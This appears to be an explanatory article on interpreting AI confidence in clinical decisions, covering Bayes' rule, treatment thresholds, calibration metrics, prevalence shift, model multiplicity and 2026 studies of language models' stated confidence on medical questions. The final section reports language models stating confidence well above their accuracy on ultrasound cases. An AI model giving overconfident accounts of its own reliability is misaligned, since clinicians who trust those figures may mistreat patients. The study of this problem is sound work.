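# Uncertainty in AI-assisted clinical decisions: what physicians can know from machine confidence, and what they answer for

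## What is a physician uncertain about, and what does an AI output add?

In AI-assisted clinical decision-making, a physician consults the output of a computer model when diagnosing a patient, predicting the course of an illness or choosing a treatment. The output may be a percentage, a mark on a scan or a page of text. It often comes with a *confidence score*, a number or phrase expressing how likely the output is to be right. Physicians made decisions under uncertainty long before such models existed, and medicine has its own terms for what they do not know and methods for calculating how to act despite it. An AI output adds one more piece of evidence to those calculations.

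### The kinds of clinical uncertainty

A woman of 58 arrives at an emergency department with chest pain and shortness of breath. Her physician is uncertain about the *diagnosis*, because she may have a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in an artery of the lung) or just a strained muscle and a cold. The *prognosis* is uncertain too, because if she does have a clot, she may recover without incident or collapse overnight. The physician is also unsure of the *effect of treatment* on her, because anticoagulants, drugs that stop clots from growing, help many patients with an embolism but cause serious bleeding in some. The decision also depends on her *values*, which a scan can't show. She may fear a bleed more than most people do, or have strong reasons for wanting to go home tonight.

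Being uncertain is not a mistake. *The Tenerife moment in health professions' education*, an article on training health workers, distinguishes uncertainty from error, which is a departure from accepted standards, and from risk, where someone knows the probabilities or can estimate them.

Paul Han and colleagues proposed a widely used taxonomy of uncertainty in 2011. *Navigating the uncertainty* describes it as sorting uncertainty by its source and by the issue it concerns. The sources are probability, ambiguity and complexity. Probability is the source when, for example, a physician knows how often a drug causes bleeding but not whether this patient will bleed. Ambiguity can arise when two good trials disagree, and complexity when a patient has four illnesses and nine prescriptions that interact. The issues are scientific, practical or personal. Scientific issues include diagnosis, prognosis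 and treatment effect, practical issues include how soon a scanner will be free, and personal issues include the patient's values.

Pomare and colleagues later compared the taxonomy with 94 articles on what health workers are unsure about. They added uncertainty about the health system and about ethics, and objected that the taxonomy makes the kinds of uncertainty look separate when in practice they overlap. The woman with chest pain is an example of this overlap, because every choice of treatment is riskier while her diagnosis is uncertain. In *CURE-AI*, Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026) compare this effect to dominoes.

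Uncertainty is also something a physician feels. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine* reviews literature in which this feeling varies with training, experience and tolerance of risk, and makes physicians hesitant to start treatment. They order more tests, refer the patient to a colleague, admit her to be safe, or wait. Poorly managed uncertainty can lead to late diagnoses and needless testing. An AI output that reassures or alarms a physician could therefore change a patient's care even if it provides little information.

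### Three kinds of AI output

A *risk score* is a model's estimate of the probability that a patient has a disease now, or will deteriorate or die within some period. The physician sees it as a number or a band such as "high risk".

An *image classifier* sorts pictures into categories, such as chest scans with and without signs of a clot. The program usually gives each scan a score and flags those that score above a cut-off the developer has chosen. A physician who sees only the flag cannot tell whether a scan barely passed the cut-off or passed it by a wide margin.

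*Language models*, programs trained on large bodies of text to write text, can produce a list of possible diagnoses or a treatment plan. Their output often expresses confidence through wording ("most likely", "consistent with") or not at all. Zikos and colleagues warn that such models write fluently and confidently by nature, which can mask uncertainty. Some developers add a separate grade. OpenEvidence, a language-model service for clinicians, now marks the published studies behind its answers from A, for rigorous systematic reviews, to D, which can mean animal data, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*. The grade applies to the studies, so a plan can rest on grade A studies and still be wrong for a particular patient, because her kidneys are failing or the diagnosis is wrong.

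In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72 per cent of US physicians had at least one AI application in their work. The association announced in March that 81 per cent use AI in their practices, up from 38 per cent in 2023 (American Medical Association, 2026). That figure covers "any awareness or use" and includes the 9 per cent who were unsure which applications their practice offered, so 72 per cent is the better estimate of use. Much of that use is administrative, such as drafting notes and discharge instructions or documenting billing codes. The most common single application was summarising research and standards of care, at 39 per cent. Only 17 per cent used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12 per cent in 2024.

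Clinical use is still growing quickly. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the physicians in a Doximity survey use AI daily, and increasingly for clinical questions. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (HealthDay, 2026) reported that 53 per cent of the primary care doctors in another November survey had used AI to review test results or imaging.

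Records of actual use support this. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence had 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* adds that a third of physicians' queries concerned treatment and management, 13.9 per cent concerned diagnosis, and about 70 per cent of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which also supplied the data. Physicians who ask about fields other than their own are the least able to notice a wrong answer. Using AI also doesn't imply trusting it. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* describes an Elsevier survey of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries, in which 49 per cent used AI at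 work and 37 per cent called AI tools trustworthy. In the United States, 19 per cent called them trustworthy.

### Bayes' rule and one patient

Suppose the physician examines the woman with chest pain and puts the probability of an embolism at 15 per cent. This is the *prior*. The physician starts from the *base rate*, the share of patients in that setting who have the condition, and adjusts it for what is particular to her. No radiologist is free to read her scan, so a program analyses it first. The program flags 90 of every 100 patients with a clot (a *sensitivity* of 90 per cent) and leaves 85 of every 100 patients without one unflagged (a *specificity* of 85 per cent).

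If the program raises a flag, the probability of a clot is neither 90 nor 85 per cent, though many people would give one of those answers. Counting 2,000 patients like her makes it easier to see why both are wrong.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| No embolism | 255 | 1,445 | 1,700 |
| Total | 525 | 1,475 | 2,000 |

Of the 525 patients with a flag, 270 have a clot, which is 51 per cent. Of the 1,475 without one, 30 have a clot, or 2 per cent. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs such updates, gives the same answer in one line:

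P(embolism, given a flag) = (0.90 × 0.15) / (0.90 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 0.51

The first product in the denominator represents the true flags and the second the false ones. There are nearly as many false flags as true ones because patients without a clot far outnumber those with one. The *false discovery rate*, the share of positive findings that are wrong, is 49 per cent here, and the *false omission rate*, the share of negative findings that are wrong, is 2 per cent.

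A flag from this program multiplies the odds of an embolism by six (0.90 divided by 0.15), and the absence of a flag divides them by eight and a half. The program contributes only these two factors, and the rest of the estimate comes from the prior. If a hospital ran the same program on patients of whom only 1 per cent had a clot, a flag would mean a probability of about 6 per cent, so about 94 of every 100 flags would be false.

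### The treatment threshold

Evidence makes a diagnosis more or less probable, but the physician usually has to either give a drug or withhold it. A probability of 51 per cent does not by itself determine which to do. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the *treatment threshold* as the link between the evidence and the decision. The threshold is the probability at which treating and not treating are equally good. *How do physicians decide to treat* uses the standard example of a sore throat. A physician who thinks a streptococcal infection is likely enough prescribes an antibiotic without being sure.

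Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out where that point lies. *The threshold model revisited* restates their derivation, which begins by assigning a value, or utility, to each of four outcomes: treated with the disease, treated without it, untreated with it and untreated without it. The *benefit* of treatment is the difference that it makes to a patient who has the disease. The *harm* is what it costs a patient who does not. If *p* is the probability of disease, treating is the better choice when

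*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × harm

and a little algebra turns this into

*p* > harm / (harm + benefit)

The treatment threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. If the benefit of an anticoagulant to a patient with a clot is nine times its harm to a patient without one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. It is this low because, at a probability of 10 per cent, nine patients take the drug needlessly for each one who needs it, and their combined harm equals the benefit to that one patient.

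Before the program ran, the woman's probability was 15 per cent, already above the threshold, so the physician should have been ready to treat. A flag raises the probability by 36 points, to 51 per cent, but doesn't change the decision. The absence of a flag lowers it by only 13 points, to 2 per cent, but this reverses the decision because the probability is now below the threshold.

For some patients, neither result would change the decision. A patient who starts at 60 per cent is still at 15 per cent after a negative result and should get the drug regardless, while one who starts at 1 per cent reaches only 6 per cent after a flag and should not. With these error rates and this threshold, the program can alter the decision only for patients who start between about 2 and 49 per cent. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) makes the same point about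 tests in general. The physician should withhold treatment without testing below a "testing" threshold, treat without testing above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between the two. These thresholds also account for the test's own risks, which narrow the range. Software that analyses an existing scan adds almost no bodily risk, but a false flag can still lead to treatment or further tests that carry such risk.

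The patient's values affect the threshold through the ratio of benefit to harm. If this woman dreads bleeding so much that the benefit is only three times the harm, her threshold is 25 per cent. At a probability of 15 per cent she should go untreated, and the only output that would now change that decision is a flag. The physician cannot tell this from the program's output, which is the same whatever her values are.

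The rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that among patients given 10 per cent, about one in ten has the disease. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* states this assumption before deriving the same kind of cut-off. The simple version of the rule also treats benefit and harm as independent of the probability, and *The threshold model revisited* considers cases where they are not. For instance, a faint, doubtful finding on a scan may mean a small clot, and a patient with a small clot may gain less from the drug.

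### Uncertainty about the machine

In the example, a negative result from the program lowers the woman's probability of a clot from 15 per cent to 2. But to trust that figure, the physician must also trust the program's sensitivity and specificity, which come from other patients, perhaps in another hospital with another scanner. An AI output can thus reduce uncertainty about the patient while adding uncertainty about the machine. Zikos and colleagues base their framework on this division, calling the ambiguity in the patient's care "external" and the variance in the software "internal". The framework, which no one has yet tested with clinicians, traces how a gap in the input data can make a prediction less certain and then lead to an invented detail in a language model's summary.

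How much the added uncertainty matters again depends on the threshold. The negative result would keep the woman's probability below 10 per cent even if the program's true sensitivity were only 50 per cent, so a physician can act on it without knowing the exact figure. But if she might need a stronger, clot-dissolving drug whose harm equals its benefit, the threshold is 50 per cent. A flag raises her probability to 51 per cent, which just justifies the drug. If the program's specificity in this hospital is 80 per cent rather than 85, the same flag raises it to only 44 per cent, which is too low to justify the drug.

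Researchers distinguish several kinds of uncertainty in a prediction. *Aleatoric uncertainty* remains however good the model is, because the available data do not determine the outcome. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the limits of the model or its training data, and more knowledge could reduce it. The classification depends on which data count as available. Zikos and colleagues class uncertainty from a missing blood test as epistemic because a physician can order the test, but for a model that never receives such tests, that uncertainty is as irreducible as chance. Their distinction still helps a physician decide whether to keep testing. The physician has reason to order a missing test if its absence explains a 20 per cent margin of uncertainty, but reason to stop testing if the margin comes from biological variability.

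*Second-order uncertainty* is uncertainty about how far a stated probability can be trusted. A risk score of 15 per cent, for example, deserves less trust when the model's training data included no patients like the one being assessed than when it included thousands.

Someone also has to answer for the consequences of using that number. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm. *Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision and accept its consequences, whether or not the law requires compensation. For example, a hospital may ask a physician to explain why she dismissed a flag even if the patient came to no harm. When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory measures by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their readiness to adopt it, they ranked clear liability frameworks first.

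## What does it mean for a machine to be 80 per cent confident?

Nobody can check a score of 80 per cent against a single patient, who either has the disease or does not. A hospital can check it against many patients. If it gathers everyone to whom a model gave 80 per cent, and about 80 in every 100 turn out to have the disease, the model is *calibrated* at that value. Writing Y = 1 for a patient who has the disease, a model is perfectly calibrated when

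P(Y = 1 | stated probability = *p*) = *p*

for every probability *p* that it gives. This is the standard definition, which van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, states in nearly the same form. It concerns groups of patients who share a score, which is why a calibrated score is harder to interpret for one patient than it looks.

### Calibration and discrimination

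Suppose that 20 per cent of the patients at a clinic have a certain disease, and that the clinic installs a program that gives every patient a risk of 20 per cent. The program is perfectly calibrated, because 20 per cent of the patients with that score have the disease. It is also useless, because it has no *discrimination*, the ability to rank patients who have the disease above those who do not.

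The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and the clinic's program has 0.5, no better than tossing a coin.

A model can also rank patients well but give badly wrong probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100. The AUROC, which measures only ranking, would stay the same, but the new probabilities would be too low to justify advanced surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk. A developer who reports only an AUROC has therefore given no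 evidence that, among patients given a probability of 80 per cent, about 80 per cent have the condition.

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration. The loosest requires only that the average score equal the base rate. The formula above corresponds to moderate calibration. Strong calibration requires the same agreement for every combination of patient characteristics, and they consider it practically unachievable. A moderately calibrated model can therefore be right about its 80 per cent group as a whole but wrong about subgroups within it. If the group is half men and half women, for instance, 90 per cent of the men and 70 per cent of the women may be ill.

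### Measuring calibration

Suppose the clinic now buys a model that does tell patients apart, and that it gives only three scores, to keep the arithmetic simple. The clinic follows 1,000 patients to see who has the disease.

| Stated risk | Patients | With the disease | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 48 | 8% | 3 points |
| 30% | 240 | 72 | 30% | 0 points |
| 80% | 160 | 80 | 50% | 30 points |

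A *reliability diagram*, or calibration plot, shows the stated risk on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model produces points on the diagonal. Here the point for 80 per cent lies far below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident about the patients it scores as most at risk. Most models give many different scores, so researchers group similar scores or fit a smooth curve to the data.

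The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of patients in each group:

ECE = 0.60 × 0.03 + 0.24 × 0 + 0.16 × 0.30 = 0.066

The average error is only 6.6 points, but the error is 30 points for the patients whom a physician is most likely to treat. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) suggests reporting the largest error as well as the average when the stakes are high.

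The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. If the model gives a patient 80 per cent, the squared difference is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the patient is ill and 0.8² = 0.64 if the patient is healthy. A lower Brier score is better, and better calibration and discrimination both lower it. The next table compares the clinic's model with the same model after the clinic has corrected its three scores to the observed 8, 30 and 50 per cent, and with the program that gives everyone 20 per cent.

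| | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as bought | 0.75 | 0.066 | 0.150 |
| Same model, corrected | 0.75 | 0 | 0.135 |
| 20% for everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.160 |

The useless program has as good an ECE as the corrected model, and a better one than the model as bought. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) gives a similar example, in which random guessing on a balanced test set yields an ECE near zero. The Brier score separates the three, but its value depends on the base rate, so it needs a comparison. In *Cardio-respiratory deep learning model to predict hospital admission*, the model had a Brier score of 0.161, against 0.198 for giving every patient the base rate of 27.1 per cent. Its ECE was 0.094, but the study divided only 118 patients into five groups, so in a group of average size one patient shifts the observed frequency by about four points.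 Van Calster and colleagues prefer the plot itself, with confidence intervals, because a summary number doesn't show whether the model's estimated risks are too high or too low.

Some scores are not probabilities. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* describes Transpara, a program that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of cancer. The developer "calibrated" the scale in a different sense, so that about a tenth of normal examinations receive each score. A 10 therefore means that the examination is among the most suspicious, but the probability of cancer may still be low. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* covers 99,489 examinations in Norway. An AI system gave 10,406 of them a score of 10, and screening found cancer in 5.9 per cent of those.

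### Why calibration does not travel

Suppose a diagnostic model is well calibrated at one clinic, where the base rate of disease is 20 per cent. A second clinic, where the base rate is 5 per cent, starts using the model, and a patient there receives a score of 80 per cent. Working in odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease, makes it easier to find what that score means there.

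1. A probability of 80 per cent is odds of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4.
2. The first clinic's base rate is odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.
3. The patient's data therefore multiplied the odds by 4 / 0.25 = 16.
4. The second clinic's base rate is odds of 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053.
5. The same data now give odds of 16 × 0.053 ≈ 0.84.
6. As a probability, that is 0.84 / 1.84 ≈ 46 per cent.

Counting patients gives the same answer. At the first clinic, of every 100 patients with a score of 80 per cent, 80 are ill and 20 are not. In an equally large population at the second clinic, illness is a quarter as common, so only 20 patients with this score are ill. Healthy patients are slightly more common, so about 24 with this score are healthy. The chance of illness is therefore 20 out of 44, or roughly 46 per cent. By the same calculation, a score of 50 per cent at the second clinic means a 17 per cent chance of illness,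 and a score must reach 95 per cent to mean an 80 per cent chance. For a drug with a treatment threshold of 50 per cent, a score of 80 per cent is high enough at the first clinic but not at the second.

The calculation assumes that the disease looks the same in both places. Ill patients produce the same range of scans and test results at both clinics, and so do healthy patients. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) expresses this assumption as an unchanged p(x | Y). The assumption can fail because a specialist hospital may see large, obvious clots and a family practice small, early ones. The same scan would then differ in how strongly it indicates a clot. Van Amsterdam cites reviews in which the sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic models vary with the base rate, a pattern known as the spectrum effect.

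Van Amsterdam also explains why prognosis can behave differently. In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the findings, so a change in how common the disease is worsens calibration but leaves discrimination unchanged. In prognosis, the findings, such as age and cholesterol, often cause the outcome. If a second clinic has more heart attacks only because its patients are older, a model that includes age already accounts for this, and adjusting for the base rate as well would count age twice. He tested part of the theory on published heart disease models. As he predicted, discrimination varied more between studies for prognostic models, with about eight times the variance found for diagnostic ones. But the data included only 11 diagnostic models and no measurements of calibration, so the claim about calibration rests on the mathematics and a simulation.

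Direct evidence for diagnostic images comes from *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, in which Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on 30 medical tasks and tested them on data with increasingly different base rates. Calibration error generally grew with the difference. A correction that used the new base rates kept the error close to zero, even when those rates were slightly wrong, and required no diagnosed cases from the new setting. Yet of 53 earlier studies that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration, and *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) still describes the problem as insufficiently addressed.

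A hospital can use its own records to fit the correction. The correction adds one constant to every score on the log-odds scale, about −1.56 in the example above. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) chooses the constant so that the average corrected score matches how often the outcome occurred among local patients whose outcomes are known. For an outcome such as two-year survival, the hospital must wait two years for those data.

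### One patient, many groups

Even a model calibrated in the right hospital gives the frequency of disease in a group, and every patient belongs to many groups. The 58-year-old woman with chest pain has also had recent surgery and has normal oxygen levels. Perhaps 15 per cent of the patients with chest pain in her emergency department have a clot, as do 40 per cent of those who have also had recent surgery, and 20 per cent of those with recent surgery and normal oxygen levels. All three figures can be correct, and she belongs to all three groups. There is no natural point at which to stop narrowing the group until it contains only her, and the frequency is then either zero or 100 per cent.

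The *reference-class problem* is that a patient's estimated risk depends on the group in which the patient is placed. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, traces it to the logician John Venn, who described it in 1866. Stern illustrates it with six patients, three of whom will have an event such as a heart attack. A method places three patients in a high-risk group, where two have the event, and three in a low-risk group, where one does. Nine different groupings fit this description, all with identical calibration and discrimination, and no patient is in the same group in all nine.

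Real models can also give the same patient different estimates. Stern describes a study by Lemeshow and colleagues of 11,320 intensive-care patients, in which two models for predicting death had similar calibration and discrimination. Their average estimates differed by only one percentage point, but for 19.8 per cent of patients the estimates differed by more than 20 points. The models used 12 and 13 risk factors and had only three in common, so they placed the same patient in different groups.

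### Equally good models, different risks

Models can also disagree when they use the same information. Developers make many choices when they build a model, and versions built with different choices often perform equally well overall but give the same patient different results. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, tested one of the least meaningful of these choices. They trained image classifiers on five kinds of medical image and made 50 copies of each classifier, which differed only in the random numbers with which part of the network began training. Apart from two copies, statistical tests could not distinguish the accuracy of the copies within each set. Yet the share of images on which the copies disagreed ranged from 1.2 per cent for one set of blood cell classifiers to 50 per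 cent for one set of breast ultrasound classifiers. These figures overstate how arbitrary a typical prediction is, because an image counts as a disagreement even if only one of the 50 copies differs, but for some patients the diagnosis still depended on a random number.

In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They varied choices that developers debate: the type of model, the measurement of the tumour, the handling of missing data and the hospital that supplied the patients. They then applied every model to the same 100 women. With 10,000 training patients per model, the middle 95 per cent of each woman's estimates spanned 39 percentage points on average, and nearly the whole scale for one woman. At the usual 10 per cent threshold for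 surgery, an average of 11 per cent of models disagreed with the majority about what to do.

The models' average AUROC was 0.93, but the worst had 0.83, and some had no clinical value by the study's own measure. A hospital that checked its models locally would reject some of them, and the range across the rest would probably be narrower. There is also evidence from outside medicine that multiplicity can be mild. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found that similarly accurate models of reoffending agreed on individual prisoners much more than in the theoretical worst case. Disagreement between models has to be measured for each application, and a hospital that buys a single model usually cannot see it.

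Stern concludes that such disagreement weakens the case for using risk estimates in the care of individuals. Barreñada and colleagues argue instead that a model which improves decisions on average is worth using even if an equally useful one would have treated different patients. Their position is stronger for a physician who has to make a decision, since ignoring the model does not reveal a truer probability. But accepting it means reading "this patient's probability is 80 per cent" as shorthand for "about 80 per cent of the patients to whom this model gives this score have the disease." If a second calibrated model gives the same patient 30 per cent, neither model need be wrong. Patients who score 80 per cent on one model and 30 per cent on the other form a new group, and neither score gives the frequency of disease in that group.

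### Probability, confidence and interval

A percentage on a screen may be the program's confidence rather than the probability of disease. Guo and colleagues define *confidence* as the probability that the predicted category is correct. If a program estimates a 3 per cent risk of embolism, it reports "no embolism" with 97 per cent confidence. Confusing the two can be dangerous, because "no embolism, 80 per cent confident" sounds reassuring but implies a 20 per cent risk, twice the 10 per cent threshold at which anticoagulants became worthwhile for the woman with chest pain. Conversely, a program that flags every risk above 10 per cent will flag a patient at 15 per cent, and the flag is useful even though it has an 85 per cent chance of being wrong.

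An *interval* around an estimate reflects how much the estimate might have changed if the developers had studied other patients from the same population. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 54-year-old with a head injury. A model called CRASH puts the risk of death or severe disability within six months at 59 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 47.7 to 69.3. The "95 per cent" describes the interval and is neither the patient's risk nor the chance that a prediction is correct. Small studies produce wide intervals. A model that Riley and colleagues built from 500 heart attack patients gave one person a 24 per cent risk of dying within 30 days, with an interval from about 8 to 58 per cent.

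The width of the interval matters mainly near the treatment threshold, as do a program's sensitivity and specificity. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* notes that an interval from 30 to 95 per cent may be harmless if every value in it counts as high risk. Riley and colleagues describe a case in which the uncertainty changes the decision. A man would choose a prostate biopsy if his cancer risk were 5 per cent or more. The standard calculation gives him a risk of 5.1 per cent, but averaging over the model's uncertainty gives 4.7 per cent, which is below his threshold.

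These intervals usually leave out disagreement between models. When Barreñada and colleagues varied only the sample of 10,000 training patients, the estimates for one woman spanned 4 points on average, compared with 39 when they varied everything. An estimate can therefore have a narrow interval even if another reasonable developer would have put it much higher or lower.

### Two reasons for the same number

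Two patients can receive the same score for different reasons. Suppose a model gives a man with a severe head injury an 80 per cent risk of death or lasting disability. The training data include thousands of patients like him, and five versions of the model put his risk between 78 and 82 per cent. The remaining doubt is *aleatoric*, which means it depends on events that have not happened yet, in his case swelling and infections. A sixth version or another thousand patients would hardly change the figure.

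Suppose a program gives a woman an 80 per cent probability of pulmonary embolism. Surgeons removed part of her lung when she was a child, and the training data contain almost no scans like hers. Five versions of the program give 99, 98, 95, 68 and 40 per cent, which average 80. Most of this doubt is *epistemic*, because the clot is either there or not, and a radiologist or a different kind of scan may settle the question. But the screen shows the same number as it did for the man.

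Comparing several versions of a model is a common way to separate the two kinds. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) explains that large disagreement between versions indicates epistemic uncertainty, while aleatoric uncertainty is high when the individual versions are, on average, unsure of their own predictions. This comparison can reveal which patients a model serves poorly. Riley and colleagues cite a study of cancer patients starting chemotherapy, in which a model's estimates of their need for acute care were more uncertain for Black patients than for other ethnic groups.

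The separation isn't clean, however. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the distinction in contradictory ways, and *Position* (2025) argues that methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are incomplete and can underestimate it. Agreement between copies can also mislead. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that nearly all of their 50 copies misclassified in the same way, so comparing the copies would have shown almost no doubt for those patients.

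## Can the confidence of today's clinical AI be believed?

In June 2026 two research groups reported how closely language models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on medical questions. Three models appeared in both studies. For two of these, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, confidence was off by an average of 6 percentage points on written exam questions. On ultrasound cases, GPT-5 was off by 18 points and Claude by 34. Calibration depends on the task as well as the model, so a good result on one kind of question is weak evidence that a model's confidence can be trusted on another.

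### Asking the model for a number

The simplest way to get a language model's confidence is to ask for it. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from an Indian collection for medical students, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After a model answered, they showed it its answer and asked it to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, used 94 quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine, each with images, a short history and a list of possible answers. Here the model gave its answer and its confidence together. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

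| Model | Exam: correct | Exam: ECE | Ultrasound: correct | Ultrasound: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 0.063 | 67% | 0.176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 0.060 | 49% | 0.340 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 0.127 | 44% | 0.468 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90% | 0.094 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | not tested | 74% | 0.208 |

Accuracy fell on the ultrasound cases, but stated confidence did not fall with it. If all of Claude's calibration error was overconfidence, its stated confidence averaged about 83 per cent, while it was right in 49 per cent of cases. An ECE from 94 cases is imprecise, but the lower end of Claude's 95 per cent interval (0.244 to 0.439) is still four times the exam figure.

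The exam figures are also less reassuring than they look. Like the clinic's program that gave every patient 20 per cent, GPT-5 could have achieved an ECE of zero by stating 91 per cent, its share of correct answers, every time. Physicians also need to know which answers are doubtful. An AUROC that compares correct answers with wrong ones measures this, but Boie and colleagues don't report one. In the ultrasound study, the AUROC was 0.72 for GPT-5 and 0.71 for Claude, but 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the four models. Gemini's confidence figures were therefore hardly better than chance at separating its correct answers from its errors.

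Calibration also varied by subject. The six models in the exam study had an average ECE of 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where they were overconfident. The researchers did not control for the difficulty of the questions, so the subject itself may not be the cause. They also wrongly equate an ECE of 0.10 with at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. A model whose stated confidence is always 90 per cent and whose answers are all correct also has an ECE of 0.10.

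Some older findings no longer hold for newer models. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, tested nine models in 2024, the best of which was GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 typically stated a confidence of 100, and its AUROC was 0.52. GPT-5 has roughly half the calibration error of GPT-4o on the exam questions, and well under half on the ultrasound cases. The claim that language models always sound certain is therefore out of date for the confidence numbers they give. But the newest models in the two June studies date from 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer ones. Both studies also let the models choose from a list of answers, which is not available with real patients.

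### Token probabilities

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If the model gives the letter B a probability of 0.62 when answering a multiple-choice question, a researcher can take 0.62 as its confidence in B without asking the model to rate its own confidence.

Bentegeac and colleagues compared token probability with stated confidence on 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. Token probability was better at separating right answers from wrong ones in all nine models. For GPT-4o, its AUROC was 0.87, against 0.70 for stated confidence. For Llama 3.1-70b, the values were 0.84 and 0.58. When GPT-4o's token probability was above the best cut-off, 98 per cent of its answers were correct, compared with 66 per cent below it. However, that cut-off rounded to 100 per cent, so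 an answer with a token probability of 99 per cent fell into the lower group. Token probability was therefore useful for ranking answers but misleading if taken at face value.

Measuring a model's confidence by its token probabilities works best when the whole answer is one letter. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a poisoning caused by certain drugs. The model wrote the term as five tokens: "Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity". It gave "Ant" a low probability, but the rest of the term was then easy to predict, so the average over the five tokens was 0.754, a high confidence for a wrong diagnosis. Long technical terms, which are common in medicine, make this problem worse.

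Before releasing a model, developers usually train it on human ratings of its answers to make it a better assistant. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) cites evidence that this training makes the model's token probabilities less reliable. Physicians often cannot see these probabilities anyway. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave the Claude and Gemini models out of their study because the developers did not provide token probabilities at the time.

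### Agreement between repeated answers

Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model answers "embolism" 19 times out of 20, that agreement can serve as its confidence. The share of the most common answer is the simplest measure, but it ignores how the other answers are spread. Three votes for A and two for B give the same 60 per cent as three for A, one for B and one for C. *Entropy* takes the spread into account:

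H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of each answer. It is zero when all the answers agree, 0.97 bits for the first pattern of votes and 1.37 for the second. Lower entropy means higher confidence.

With free text, a program first has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Suppose a model is asked the same question about a woman with chest pain ten times and answers "pulmonary embolism" four times, "a blood clot in the lung" three times, "PE" once and "pneumonia" twice. Treating these as four different answers gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. But the first three name the same disease, and grouping them leaves eight answers for embolism and two for pneumonia, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. The entropy of the grouped answers is called *semantic entropy*. The usual version, which *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) sets out,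 adds up the probabilities the model gave to the answers in each group instead of counting the answers.

Han and colleagues gave each ultrasound case to each model 20 times and calculated an entropy-based confidence. This measure had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the first stated confidence in all four models. For Gemini 3 Pro, the ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.119 and the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.78. But for Claude the AUROC was slightly lower than with stated confidence, and for GPT-4o neither method did significantly better than chance.

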